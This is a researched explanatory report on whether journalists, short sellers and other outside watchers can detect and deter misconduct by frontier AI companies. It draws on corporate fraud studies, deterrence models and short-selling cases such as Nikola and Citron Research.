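# How effective informal public scrutiny is as an oversight mechanism for frontier AI companies

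## What is informal public scrutiny, and how could it restrain a company?

Informal public scrutiny is the examination of a company by outsiders who publish what they find but have no legal power to inspect the company, demand documents or question managers under oath. Journalists and activist short sellers do this for a living. Activist short sellers borrow and sell a company's shares, publish allegations against the company and profit if the price falls. Online communities, volunteer researchers and small watchdog groups also scrutinize companies, usually for little or no money. These outsiders sometimes expose misconduct, and companies sometimes change course afterwards.

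Misconduct can mean breaking the law, breaking a public commitment, or concealing a serious risk or harm. Broken commitments matter a good deal for frontier AI companies because many of their safety promises began as voluntary ones. By late 2023, 15 AI companies had signed commitments to the White House that called for outsiders to probe their models for failures. A company that signed but skipped this testing would have broken a public commitment without breaking the law.

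Regulators, by contrast, can compel companies to cooperate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with live access to monitoring data, and drug makers must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An auditor under contract also sees inside the company, but only because the company agrees to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for checks based on deep access to non-public information. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent organisations to do similar work, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). The company's own staff and committees handle internal compliance. They see the most, but they answer to the company.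 For example, the decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not public, according to a 2026 commentary in Just Security.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six things that outside examiners of any kind need: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Informal scrutineers have little access and usually few resources. Their strength is independence, since the company neither chooses nor pays them. Formal oversight has failed partly because it lacked independence. The auditors of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, did not report its fraud, and Anderljung and colleagues attribute this partly to the auditors' dependence on Enron's management.

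Informal scrutiny can also trigger formal oversight. Political scientists speak of "fire alarm" oversight, in which dissatisfied groups alert officials, who then respond. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe US congressional committees responding this way.

What outsiders look for depends on what they stand to gain. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Access to information and the prospect of money made people significantly more likely to bring a fraud to light. Reputation was a weak motive, except for journalists in large cases. Short sellers can make money from scrutiny, but only if there are shares to sell. Journalists can build a reputation with a big story about a famous company, but they gain little from reporting a technical breach there. Members of online communities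 mostly want a product that works or their peers' respect. Volunteer researchers may be able to publish their findings, and watchdog groups gain influence and donations. Many of the people with the skill to examine an AI company therefore have no financial reason to do so.

### What outsiders can see of a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The company must train such models or significantly extend their abilities, so the many firms that only build products on somebody else's model don't count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify.

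Outsiders can see what these companies sell and what they publish. Anyone with an account can probe a chatbot and post the result. Developers publish system cards, which report a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and handle severe risks. A critic can hold a company to what these documents say. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) applied this sort of scrutiny, turning each promise into a criterion and checking the companies' public record against it.

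Training is much harder to see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team rewrote many indicators and added companies, but some developers had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. The most opaque topics included training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Developers publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

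Companies also use their most capable models internally, on their own code and research, sometimes in versions that lack the usual refusals. As Kwon and Casper note, users complain about a public product, researchers test it, and reporters and rivals pay attention to it. But outsiders learn about an internal system only if the company decides to disclose something. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) compares the safety constraints on internal and public systems, but it labels the comparison speculative because outsiders lack insight into the internal ones.

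Outsiders don't learn of an accident with such a system unless it affects computers outside the company, an employee talks or a law requires a report. California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents within 15 days and summarize the risks from internal use every quarter. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what companies must make public about internal use. They also concede that a company which reveals how little its staff supervise internal models may attract public or regulatory attention. The prospect of scrutiny therefore gives companies a reason not to disclose such information.

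### From a trace to a correction

Scrutiny starts from a public trace, meaning evidence of a company's conduct that outsiders can see without the company's permission, such as product behaviour, a server log or a filing. Five things must then happen for scrutiny to restrain the company. Someone must notice the trace and recognise that something is wrong. Someone must verify it, which can take expertise, money or confirmation from an insider. Someone must publish it where people will read it. A party with leverage over the company must react. The company must then correct its conduct rather than deny the charge, wait for attention to fade or hide the conduct better.

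Google's Gemini 2.5 model is a modest example of informal public scrutiny. Google released the model card and technical report only after a significant delay. Until then, anyone could easily check that the documents were missing and compare this with Google's public commitment to release such documents. Stanford University (2025) reported that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, but it is hard to judge from outside how much their attention sped up the release. An allegation that a company ignored a dangerous test result would be far harder to confirm.

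Publication helps only if it reaches the right people. Baloria and Heese argue in *Effects of Media Slant* that an outlet's influence over a company's reputation depends partly on the size and nature of its audience. In *Civil society, the media and internet as tools for creating accountability*, Peruzzotti and Smulovitz (2002) found that many Latin American civic groups' demands for fair trials and equal treatment put real pressure on the political system only after the media covered them widely.

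The reaction of a party with leverage is the step outsiders control least. Newspapers do not vote at shareholder meetings or set managers' pay, but *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) gives three reasons why managers care what they print. Coverage can push politicians to pass or enforce laws, lower managers' standing with shareholders and future employers, and embarrass managers before society at large, including their families and the local country club. In 1992 the shareholder activist Robert Monks bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that named the directors of the retailer Sears as its "non-performing assets". Monks had won only 12 percent of the vote in the previous board election, but the directors adopted many of Monks's proposals.

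The experience of the California public pension fund CalPERS is closer to a test of publicity's effect. The fund used to press underperforming companies to change and threaten them with publicity if they refused. In 1991 it dropped the publicity and tried quiet persuasion. Only 2 of 12 companies reached acceptable agreements and 3 refused to meet its officials, so the fund went back to naming companies the following year. These are hand-picked cases, and CalPERS was a large shareholder that could also contest board elections. A volunteer researcher lacks that leverage and has to rely on others who have it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that, for frontier AI, these might be the asset managers and pension funds that hold the shares, and the hospitals, banks and insurers that use the models.

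A failure at any step stops the process. The chance that a trace leads to a correction is therefore the product of five probabilities, each of them conditional on the success of the steps before it:

P(correction, given a trace) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.7. The probability that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so roughly five traces in six fail at some step. If only half of all misconduct leaves a trace, the probability that a given instance of misconduct makes it through every step drops to about 0.08.

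Because the chances of the steps multiply, improving the weakest step can raise the overall chance of success the most. If four steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and the fifth has a 0.1 chance, the chance that all five succeed is about 0.07. Doubling the fifth step's chance doubles the overall chance, while making one of the other steps certain raises it by only a ninth. More watchers also help. With three independent attempts, each with a 0.17 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 0.42. Real attempts are seldom independent, though, because the watchers look at the same traces and appeal to the same lawmakers and investors.

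### When misconduct does not pay

Scrutiny that exposes few cases could still prevent many. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats offending as an ordinary choice: a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In its simplest form, with everything counted in money, misconduct does not pay when

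p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L the loss that follows detection and G the gain from the misconduct.

Suppose a company gains 10 from misconduct and loses 30 if the misconduct is detected. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected loss is 6, so the company still gains on average. At 0.5, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain. The break-even probability is one in three. A larger loss can make up for a low probability of detection. At 0.2, any loss above 50 would deter the company.

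A discovery that nobody acts on does the company no harm, so p has to be the probability that the chain is completed, up to the point where a party with leverage reacts. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.7, p is about 0.24 and the expected loss is 7.2. In the invented example, the company would then still gain from misconduct even if every case left a trace. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment does, and adds that no prominent theory had explained why. If the same is true of companies, more watchers would deter misconduct more than larger fines would.

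The condition assumes that the person who decides knows p and bears L, but managers may misjudge p. *Guanxi, overconfidence and corporate fraud in China*, a 2021 analysis of 15,109 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies, found that overconfidence induces fraud. If L is 30, a manager who thinks p is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 expects to lose 3 instead of 15, and goes ahead.

The loss may also fall on people other than the manager who causes it. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) observe that managers who own little of the stock might break the law even when doing so costs the company more than it brings in. For example, an executive who owns 2 percent of the shares bears only 0.6 of a company loss of 30, so a private gain of 1 would be worth taking even if detection were certain. Public shaming, as in the Sears case, does reach the individual, and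 Dyck and Zingales note that no insurance policy covers it. But the company takes harm to users and the public into account only if a court, regulator, customer or investor makes it do so.

### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

A count of exposed cases is a poor measure of how well scrutiny works, because it leaves out both the misconduct that nobody detected and the misconduct that scrutiny deterred. *Corporate Securities Fraud* (Wang, 2013) notes that fraud data contain only detected cases, and that models that overlook this can misjudge policies against fraud. If 3 percent of companies get caught in a given year, the true rate of misconduct could be 3 percent with perfect detection, or 30 percent if only one case in ten is detected. A rise in exposures might likewise come from sharper scrutiny or from worse behaviour.

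One way around the problem is to use a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes scrutiny for some companies and not for others. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the fall of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for the next big scandal. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, which the extra attention could not have deterred because it came as a surprise.

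The comparison assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. Any extra fraud exposed among them is therefore fraud that ordinary scrutiny would have missed. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that about three times as much came to light among Andersen's clients, which implies that at most about a third does in normal times. The true share may be lower because even the closer scrutiny of these clients will not have found everything.

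Some of that extra scrutiny came from auditors with full access to the books, so the result doesn't measure informal scrutiny alone, and it covers only detection. Measuring deterrence requires a change in scrutiny that companies know about while they are still deciding how to behave. Both detection and deterrence are hard to study in frontier AI because there are few companies, they attract public attention at about the same time, and their products and the laws that govern them keep changing. Most of the measurements come from other industries, and the evidence on AI companies consists mainly of individual cases.

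## Who uncovers corporate fraud, and how much is never uncovered?

The most detailed evidence on who finds corporate misconduct comes from Dyck and colleagues, who built their sample from securities class actions against large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In these suits, shareholders jointly sue a company over losses they blame on false or missing information. Specialist law firms file them almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company rarely comes to light without leading to one.

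Many of the suits have no merit, so the researchers filtered them. They began with 2,171 suits and kept the 501 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and a few special types, such as disputes over how banks allocated newly issued shares. Finally, they dropped 14 cases in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would turn out wrong. The remaining 216 cases include those against Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom.

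All 216 cases are only allegations that a company broke the law. Directors' insurance does not pay out once a court has found fraud, so the companies settle first and almost never admit wrongdoing. Some may involve gross negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

### Who found the frauds

Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought the fraud to light. They sometimes credit someone other than the person who became famous for it. In the Enron case, for example, the media labelled employee Sherron Watkins the whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. A year later, they reclassified all the cases without looking at their earlier answers.

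A newspaper or magazine got credit for uncovering a fraud only if its story cited no other source, named or unnamed. Employees may still have secretly tipped off reporters, so the count probably understates what employees contributed and overstates what journalists found on their own.

Short sellers were harder to count because a company may sue them or cut them off from information, which gives them reason to hide. The researchers therefore looked at how many of a company's shares investors had sold short in the three months before the fraud came out. If the figure was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year, they credited short sellers with the discovery. This raised the short sellers' count from 5 cases to 22. In the 17 added cases, investors were betting against the company, but the trading data do not show whether they published anything or tipped off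 a journalist.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who uncovered the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, with a cap so that a few very large cases such as Enron do not dominate.

| Who first brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
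|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
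| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to police company accounts, found only 26 of the 152 cases. Journalists and short sellers, who come closest to informal public scrutiny, found 42, or 28 percent. Without the 17 cases inferred from trading data, their share would be 19 percent. Counting analysts, who also publish views on companies they have no power to inspect, would raise the share to 41 percent. But until 2000, US rules let analysts talk privately with executives, so they were not always working from public information.

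The media's share nearly doubles in the weighted column because journalists exposed the biggest cases. The median company they exposed had $11.4 billion in assets, compared with $4.3 billion for all the companies that outsiders or employees exposed. Half of the 20 media cases broke in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. Another four broke in small trade publications, such as *The Cancer Letter*, which exposed the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest a specialist newsletter can find fraud that the general press misses.

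### What each group gains or loses by speaking

To explain this pattern, Dyck and colleagues compared groups by their rewards for exposing fraud and their access to information. Groups with a financial reward were 23 percentage points more likely to be the one that exposed a given fraud, and groups with a career reward were 11.5 points more likely. Groups without direct access to inside information were 15 points less likely.

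When the researchers weighted the cases by size, the effect of access was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the difficulty of obtaining information stops mattering when the stakes are high, which would be good news for scrutiny of AI companies. The data support this conclusion only weakly. The estimated coefficient shrank by only about a quarter, while its standard error grew by about 70 percent, so access may well matter in big cases too.

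Auditors have excellent access to information about a company but poor incentives to expose fraud. Those who exposed a fraud lost the client in half of the cases, compared with about 15 percent when somebody else exposed it and a normal rate of 5 percent for large companies. Exposing fraud also did not win auditors significantly more new clients.

Journalists did better. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 others in similar jobs at the same outlets. Three years later, the two groups had been promoted at similar rates (24 and 22 percent), but only 6 percent of those who had exposed a fraud had been demoted, against 26 percent of the others. Analysts who exposed frauds were no more likely than other analysts to move up. Half of them already held a top ranking at the time, compared with about a tenth of the other analysts who followed the same companies,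 so perhaps only established analysts can risk making such accusations or get people to believe them.

Employees who exposed fraud took the greatest risk. More than a third hid their names. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, found that he could make little money from his information about the company. He tried to sell Dynegy's shares short but stopped when he realised this would break insider-trading rules. A short seller took the information without paying, a newspaper refused to pay, and a lawyer for shareholders offered only a small consulting contract.

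Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Three cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample brought rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The government pays for much of US health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify for a reward. The study found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and only 14 percent elsewhere.

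They also tested other explanations for why employees exposed a larger share of the fraud in health care. Health care had a lower share of frivolous suits than other industries, which suggests that false accusations were not the reason. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to come forward, so heavy regulation does not seem to be the reason either. Companies with fewer layers of management did see more employee whistleblowing, but this did not account for the difference. The reward is therefore the most likely explanation, but the evidence is limited. Employees exposed the fraud in 7 of 17 health care cases and 19 of 135 cases elsewhere, so three or four cases more or less would change the comparison considerably.

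Legal protection without a reward seems to have been less effective. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, strengthened employees' protection against dismissal. Employees' share of fraud discoveries then fell from 18 to 13 percent. The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent after the act and related reforms gave them new duties and made them less dependent on management. So many rules changed at once that nobody can separate their effects, and a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that employees reported fewer frauds. But if protection had led many more employees to come forward, their share would probably have risen.

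### How much never comes to light

To estimate how many frauds nobody found, Dyck and colleagues turned the Arthur Andersen comparison into a formula. They start from a rule of probability:

share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the chance that a fraud comes to light. If Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, and if the extra scrutiny after the auditor's collapse exposed every fraud among them, then

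detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's former clients caught

The researchers compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other large companies and counted frauds that came to light by the end of 2003. The detection rate varied with the measure of fraud. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrections of accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They based it on the auditor-detected frauds and the corrected accounts because a new auditor is best placed to find these.

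In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by a detection rate of 0.33 gives the headline estimate that about 10 percent were committing securities fraud, with a confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent. The same method implies that 41 percent misreported their accounts in some way, often less seriously. The headline estimate would fall to about 7 percent with the detection rate of 0.47 that the researchers measured for securities fraud itself. A 2014 draft by Dyck and colleagues estimated that only a quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies was fraudulent.

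The evidence mostly supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. On eight measures of actual or likely fraud between 1998 and 2000, they did not look more fraudulent. They had more debt and were more often utilities, but leaving out the industries in which Andersen had unusually many or few clients barely changed the results. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, frauds came to light at about the same rate in both groups. This suggests that Andersen's clients were not inherently more prone to fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

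The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed everything, is surely false. About a quarter of the former clients changed audit firm but kept the same audit partner, who had little reason to expose old mistakes. New auditors also have no particular way to discover some kinds of fraud, such as price fixing. If the scrutiny found only 80 percent of the frauds, the true detection rate in normal times would be about 0.26 instead of 0.33. Other companies also faced more suspicion than usual after Enron, so the estimate overstates normal detection.

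### How large the loss must be

With a detection rate of one third, deterrence (p × L > G) requires a loss more than three times the gain. Across the confidence interval for the detection rate, the minimum loss ranges from about 2.2 to 4.2 times the gain.

Dyck and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that a detected fraud costs a company about 25 percent of its share value. At a one-third chance of detection, the expected loss from being caught is about 8 percent. An undetected fraud costs about 11 percent, partly because of the cover-up. Averaged over detected and undetected cases, a fraud costs shareholders about 16 percent of the company's value, so few frauds can be worthwhile for them. One company in ten commits fraud anyway, which fits the earlier point that the managers who decide often own little of the stock and bear little of the loss.

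Informal scrutiny on its own would deter far less. Journalists and short sellers were the first to expose 42 of the 216 frauds, or 19 percent. If only a third of all frauds come to light, these two groups are the first to expose about 6.5 percent of the total, and the loss would have to be about 15 times the gain to deter fraud. This rough calculation probably understates their value, because it counts only the cases they exposed first, and they also spread and test accusations that others have made. On the other hand, some of the frauds they exposed would have come out without them.

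### Would AI companies face the same odds?

A detection rate of one third is probably too high for risks that an AI company conceals internally, and it may be too low for broken promises that any user can see. The companies in these studies differ from AI companies in several ways, some of which make detection more likely and others less likely.

The studies cover publicly traded companies. Analysts, short sellers and shareholders' law firms exposed 48 of the 216 frauds, and all three have much less reason to examine a company without traded shares. If nobody else had found those 48, the detection rate would fall from a third to about a quarter, and the loss from being caught would have to be nearly four times the gain to deter fraud. Even at a listed company, a broken safety commitment is unlikely to prompt a class action or reward a short seller if it does not move the share price.

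Audited accounts make fraud easier to detect. Accounting rules define what a company must report, an outside firm checks the report every year, and any later correction leaves a public record. AI companies have no such common rules for much of what they report about safety, and Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often cannot repeat the companies' tests. This makes misreporting harder to detect, especially when a company has softened or left out test results.

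Industry regulators exposed 20 of the frauds, sometimes while using their powers for an unrelated purpose, as happened at the drug maker Schein Pharmaceutical. AI companies face few inspectors who could discover misconduct in this way.

US securities law forbids both false statements about important facts and omissions that make other statements misleading, so securities fraud can extend well beyond accounting. After prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with price fixing, shareholders sued because it had not disclosed that much of its revenue depended on the scheme. A listed AI company that hid a serious legal violation might face a similar suit. But breaking a voluntary commitment may not count as fraud, which gives lawyers, regulators and reward-seeking employees less reason to look for hidden breaches and makes those breaches less likely to come out. When a company openly breaks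 a promise, such as by not publishing a document, critics can still point this out without having to prove intent or financial harm.

Fame makes a company's fraud more likely to be detected. Journalists were most successful at uncovering fraud at large, well-known companies, and frontier AI companies attract more attention than most companies in the sample did. That attention also gives an employee with evidence more reporters to choose from, but it helps much less when the evidence is a technical record that only a few people inside the company have seen.

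## Do short sellers find and deter misconduct, and can they act on AI companies?

Short sellers earn more the further their findings push down a share price. Dyck and colleagues credited them with exposing about one in seven of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light, though they based this mostly on trading data rather than published accusations. Whether short sellers could also expose misconduct at frontier AI companies depends on how a short sale makes money and on whether the misconduct lowers a share price.

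### How a short sale makes and loses money

A short seller sells first and buys later. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and an investor believes that its accounts are false. The investor's broker finds a shareholder, often a pension fund or index fund, who will lend 1,000 shares for a fee. The investor sells the borrowed shares for $100,000. The broker keeps this money as security and asks for more on top, in the United States normally another 50 percent at the start. The investor then waits or, if an activist, publishes the evidence. If the price falls to $70, the investor buys 1,000 shares for $70,000, returns them to the lender and has made $30,000 before costs. At a borrowing fee of 3 percent a year, six months cost about $1,500. The investor must also pay the lender any dividends that fall due in the meantime. In general,

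profit = N × (P₀ − P₁) − fees − dividends − research costs

where N is the number of shares, P₀ the price at which the investor sold them and P₁ the price at which the investor buys them back.

The investor can gain at most $100,000, because a share price cannot fall below zero, but the possible loss has no limit. If the price rises to $134, the investor loses $34,000, and at $300 the loss is $200,000, twice the value of the original sale. The broker also demands more security as the price rises, and a short seller who cannot supply it has to buy the shares back at a high price. The lender can usually ask for the shares back at any time, too. A short seller who makes a true accusation two years before the price falls can therefore lose as much as one whose accusation is false.

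These risks restrict what a short seller can afford to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs $200,000, and the resulting report has a 0.6 chance of cutting the share price by 30 percent. If the report fails, the price rises by 10 percent. The expected gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14 percent of the position, or 12.5 percent after six months of borrowing fees, so the short seller needs a position of $1.6 million to recover the $200,000. If a successful report would cut the price by only 5 percent, the expected gain is negative, so no position is large enough to recover the cost.

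### What short sellers find

In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) examined companies that had misrepresented their financial statements. Over the 19 months before the misrepresentation became public, short interest (the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back) rose steadily relative to its expected level, especially when the misconduct was severe. Misconduct was also discovered sooner when there was more short selling, and short selling limited how much false earnings inflated share prices.

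Short sellers evidently recognise many frauds early, but it is less clear that they cause the frauds to be discovered. The warning signs that attract them, such as sales growing much faster than cash receipts, may also attract auditors and journalists. Still, US exchanges publish short interest twice a month, so even a short seller who says nothing publicly gives others a signal to follow up.

Activist short sellers also publish their evidence. In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, Ljungqvist and Qian (2016) explain that a small fund may be unable to borrow many shares or to hold out for long while the price moves against it. By publishing, it can persuade existing shareholders to sell, which brings the price down sooner. They studied 124 US campaigns between 2006 and 2011. After publication, shareholders sold, trading surged and many more people looked up the company's official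 filings, which suggests that at least some investors checked the accusations instead of just copying others. Ljungqvist and Qian put the total loss in market value at $14.8 billion, or about $119 million per campaign. A fall in price doesn't prove misconduct, though, since investors can also believe a false report.

A short seller's accusation against the electric-truck maker Nikola proved correct. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, a small activist firm, alleged that a Nikola truck shown driving along a desert road in a promotional video was in fact rolling downhill. Hindenburg drew on the public video and on evidence from insiders. Nikola conceded that the truck had not moved under its own power. The founder, Trevor Milton, resigned within two weeks, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2022. President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

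### Do managers behave better when short selling is easier?

The best-known evidence on deterrence comes from an SEC programme called Regulation SHO, which created a natural experiment. US rules known as price tests restricted short selling while a share price was falling. From 2005 to 2007, the SEC lifted these tests for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US listed companies. It ranked the shares by trading volume and picked every third one, so the choice had nothing to do with how the companies behaved. Managers at the chosen companies knew that short selling their shares had become easier.

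Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, compared these pilot companies with the rest. They measured discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that the company's business does not explain. They also measured how often companies narrowly beat their earnings targets, which can mean that managers adjusted the figures. Both measures fell at the pilot companies during the programme and returned to their earlier levels when it ended. A lasting difference between the two groups could not easily produce this pattern. But adjusting earnings is often legal, so the finding concerns conduct related to fraud more than fraud itself.

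The researchers also found that pilot companies were more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the programme, which suggests better detection, as in the Arthur Andersen comparison. The gap between the groups narrowed as the researchers included frauds that began after the programme started, according to a summary of the study by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017).

Deterrence could explain the narrowing. Suppose that 100 companies in each group commit fraud, and that the detection rate is 0.3 for ordinary companies and 0.4 for pilot companies. At first, 30 ordinary companies and 40 pilot companies get caught. If the higher risk then deters a quarter of the fraudulent pilot companies, only 75 commit fraud and 0.4 × 75 = 30 get caught. Both groups now have 30 exposures, although the pilot group has 25 fewer frauds. Another explanation is that many frauds that began during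 the programme probably came to light after 2007, when both groups faced the same rules again. The groups' detection rates would then have been similar even without deterrence.

A more general objection is that too many researchers used the same experiment. The economics blog Marginal Revolution noted in *The Danger of Reusing Natural Experiments* (2019) that more than fifty other studies had drawn on it. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, fifty independent tests for effects that do not exist would have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of producing at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.1 percent for fifty tests.

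Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, applied corrections of this kind to Regulation SHO and to another popular experiment, state laws on company takeovers. Many results that had looked significant when tested alone were no longer significant. This does not show that any particular result is false. Earnings are also an obvious place to look for an effect of short selling, so it may be unfair to hold that study to the same standard as one that tested a less plausible outcome. But the finding needs stronger support than its original significance test suggested.

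In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues argue that the programme could change managers' behaviour only if it increased short selling, lowered share prices or at least frightened managers. They tested all three channels and found no support for any of them. They also reanalysed the earnings study and argued that its results depended on choices about the sample and the statistical model. Fang, Huang and Karpoff replied, defending their findings. The threat of short selling might work without much extra short selling, because managers who behave give short sellers nothing to attack. But this explanation would be more convincing if there were independent signs that managers felt threatened.

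*The Invisible Hand of Short Selling* (Massa, Zhang and Zhang, 2015) compared companies in 33 countries and found less earnings manipulation where more shares were available to borrow. This is weaker evidence than a clean experiment would provide, because companies whose shares are easy to borrow differ from others in many ways. Short sellers probably speed up the detection of accounting fraud. A deterrent effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. None of these studies measures how short selling affects broken safety promises or concealed risks to the public.

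### When short sellers mislead

A short seller can profit from a false accusation as well as from a true one. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, examined 1,720 attacks on medium-sized and large companies by pseudonymous authors between 2010 and 2017. He reports that share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply recovered. Unusual trading in options, which are contracts that allow a large bet on a price for a small outlay, accompanied the attacks. Mitts estimates the mispricing at more than $20 billion. An analysis of writing style suggested that authors who had lost the market's trust started again under new names.

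A company's share price should stay down once investors know it is a fraud, so the recoveries suggest that many attacks were false or exaggerated. A recovery isn't conclusive, because investors can overreact to a true report. Defenders of short sellers also point out that a pseudonym protects the author from a company that might sue. The finding does not apply to firms that publish under their own name, because they need investors to believe their next report too. Accusations are therefore easier to trust when the accuser has a reputation to lose. Anonymous accusers are also a problem on investor forums, where false allegations are common.

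Being well known does not prevent a short seller from misleading investors. On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research and often appeared on business television, of one count of running a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, Left made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by publishing strong opinions and then trading against them. He also concealed financial ties with hedge funds.

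One of the trades was a bet that shares in Nvidia, now the main supplier of AI chips, would rise. In November 2018 Left asked a portfolio manager to put together an argument that the shares had fallen too far, using the best ideas from other analysts' notes. Left bought options that would expire three days later and announced that Citron was buying. The shares stood at about $144, and Left predicted that they would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later Left sold the whole position, with the shares at around $150, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the share price was back at $144.

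The prosecutors did not need to prove that Left's research was wrong. The law firm Fenwick, in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that focused on trading rather than on false research. Regulators later pursued some of Left's targets over fraudulent practices. In 2012, Left called the Chinese property company Evergrande insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal found his report misleading and banned him from the city's markets for five years. Evergrande collapsed in 2021, and Chinese regulators later found that it had inflated its revenue by $78 billion in 2019 and 2020. Those findings don't prove that Left was right about the accounts in 2012, but they make the ban look less wise.

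An important issue at the trial was a disclaimer in which Left told readers that Citron might trade at any time. Prosecutors said this was misleading because Left already knew it would, and the judge told jurors to consider whether he should have said so. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge based this instruction on a case about what companies tell their own investors, to whom they owe duties that a commentator does not. Muddy Waters has nevertheless changed its disclaimer, as Institutional Investor reported in *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The disclaimer used to warn that the firm would begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and now adds "possibly all".

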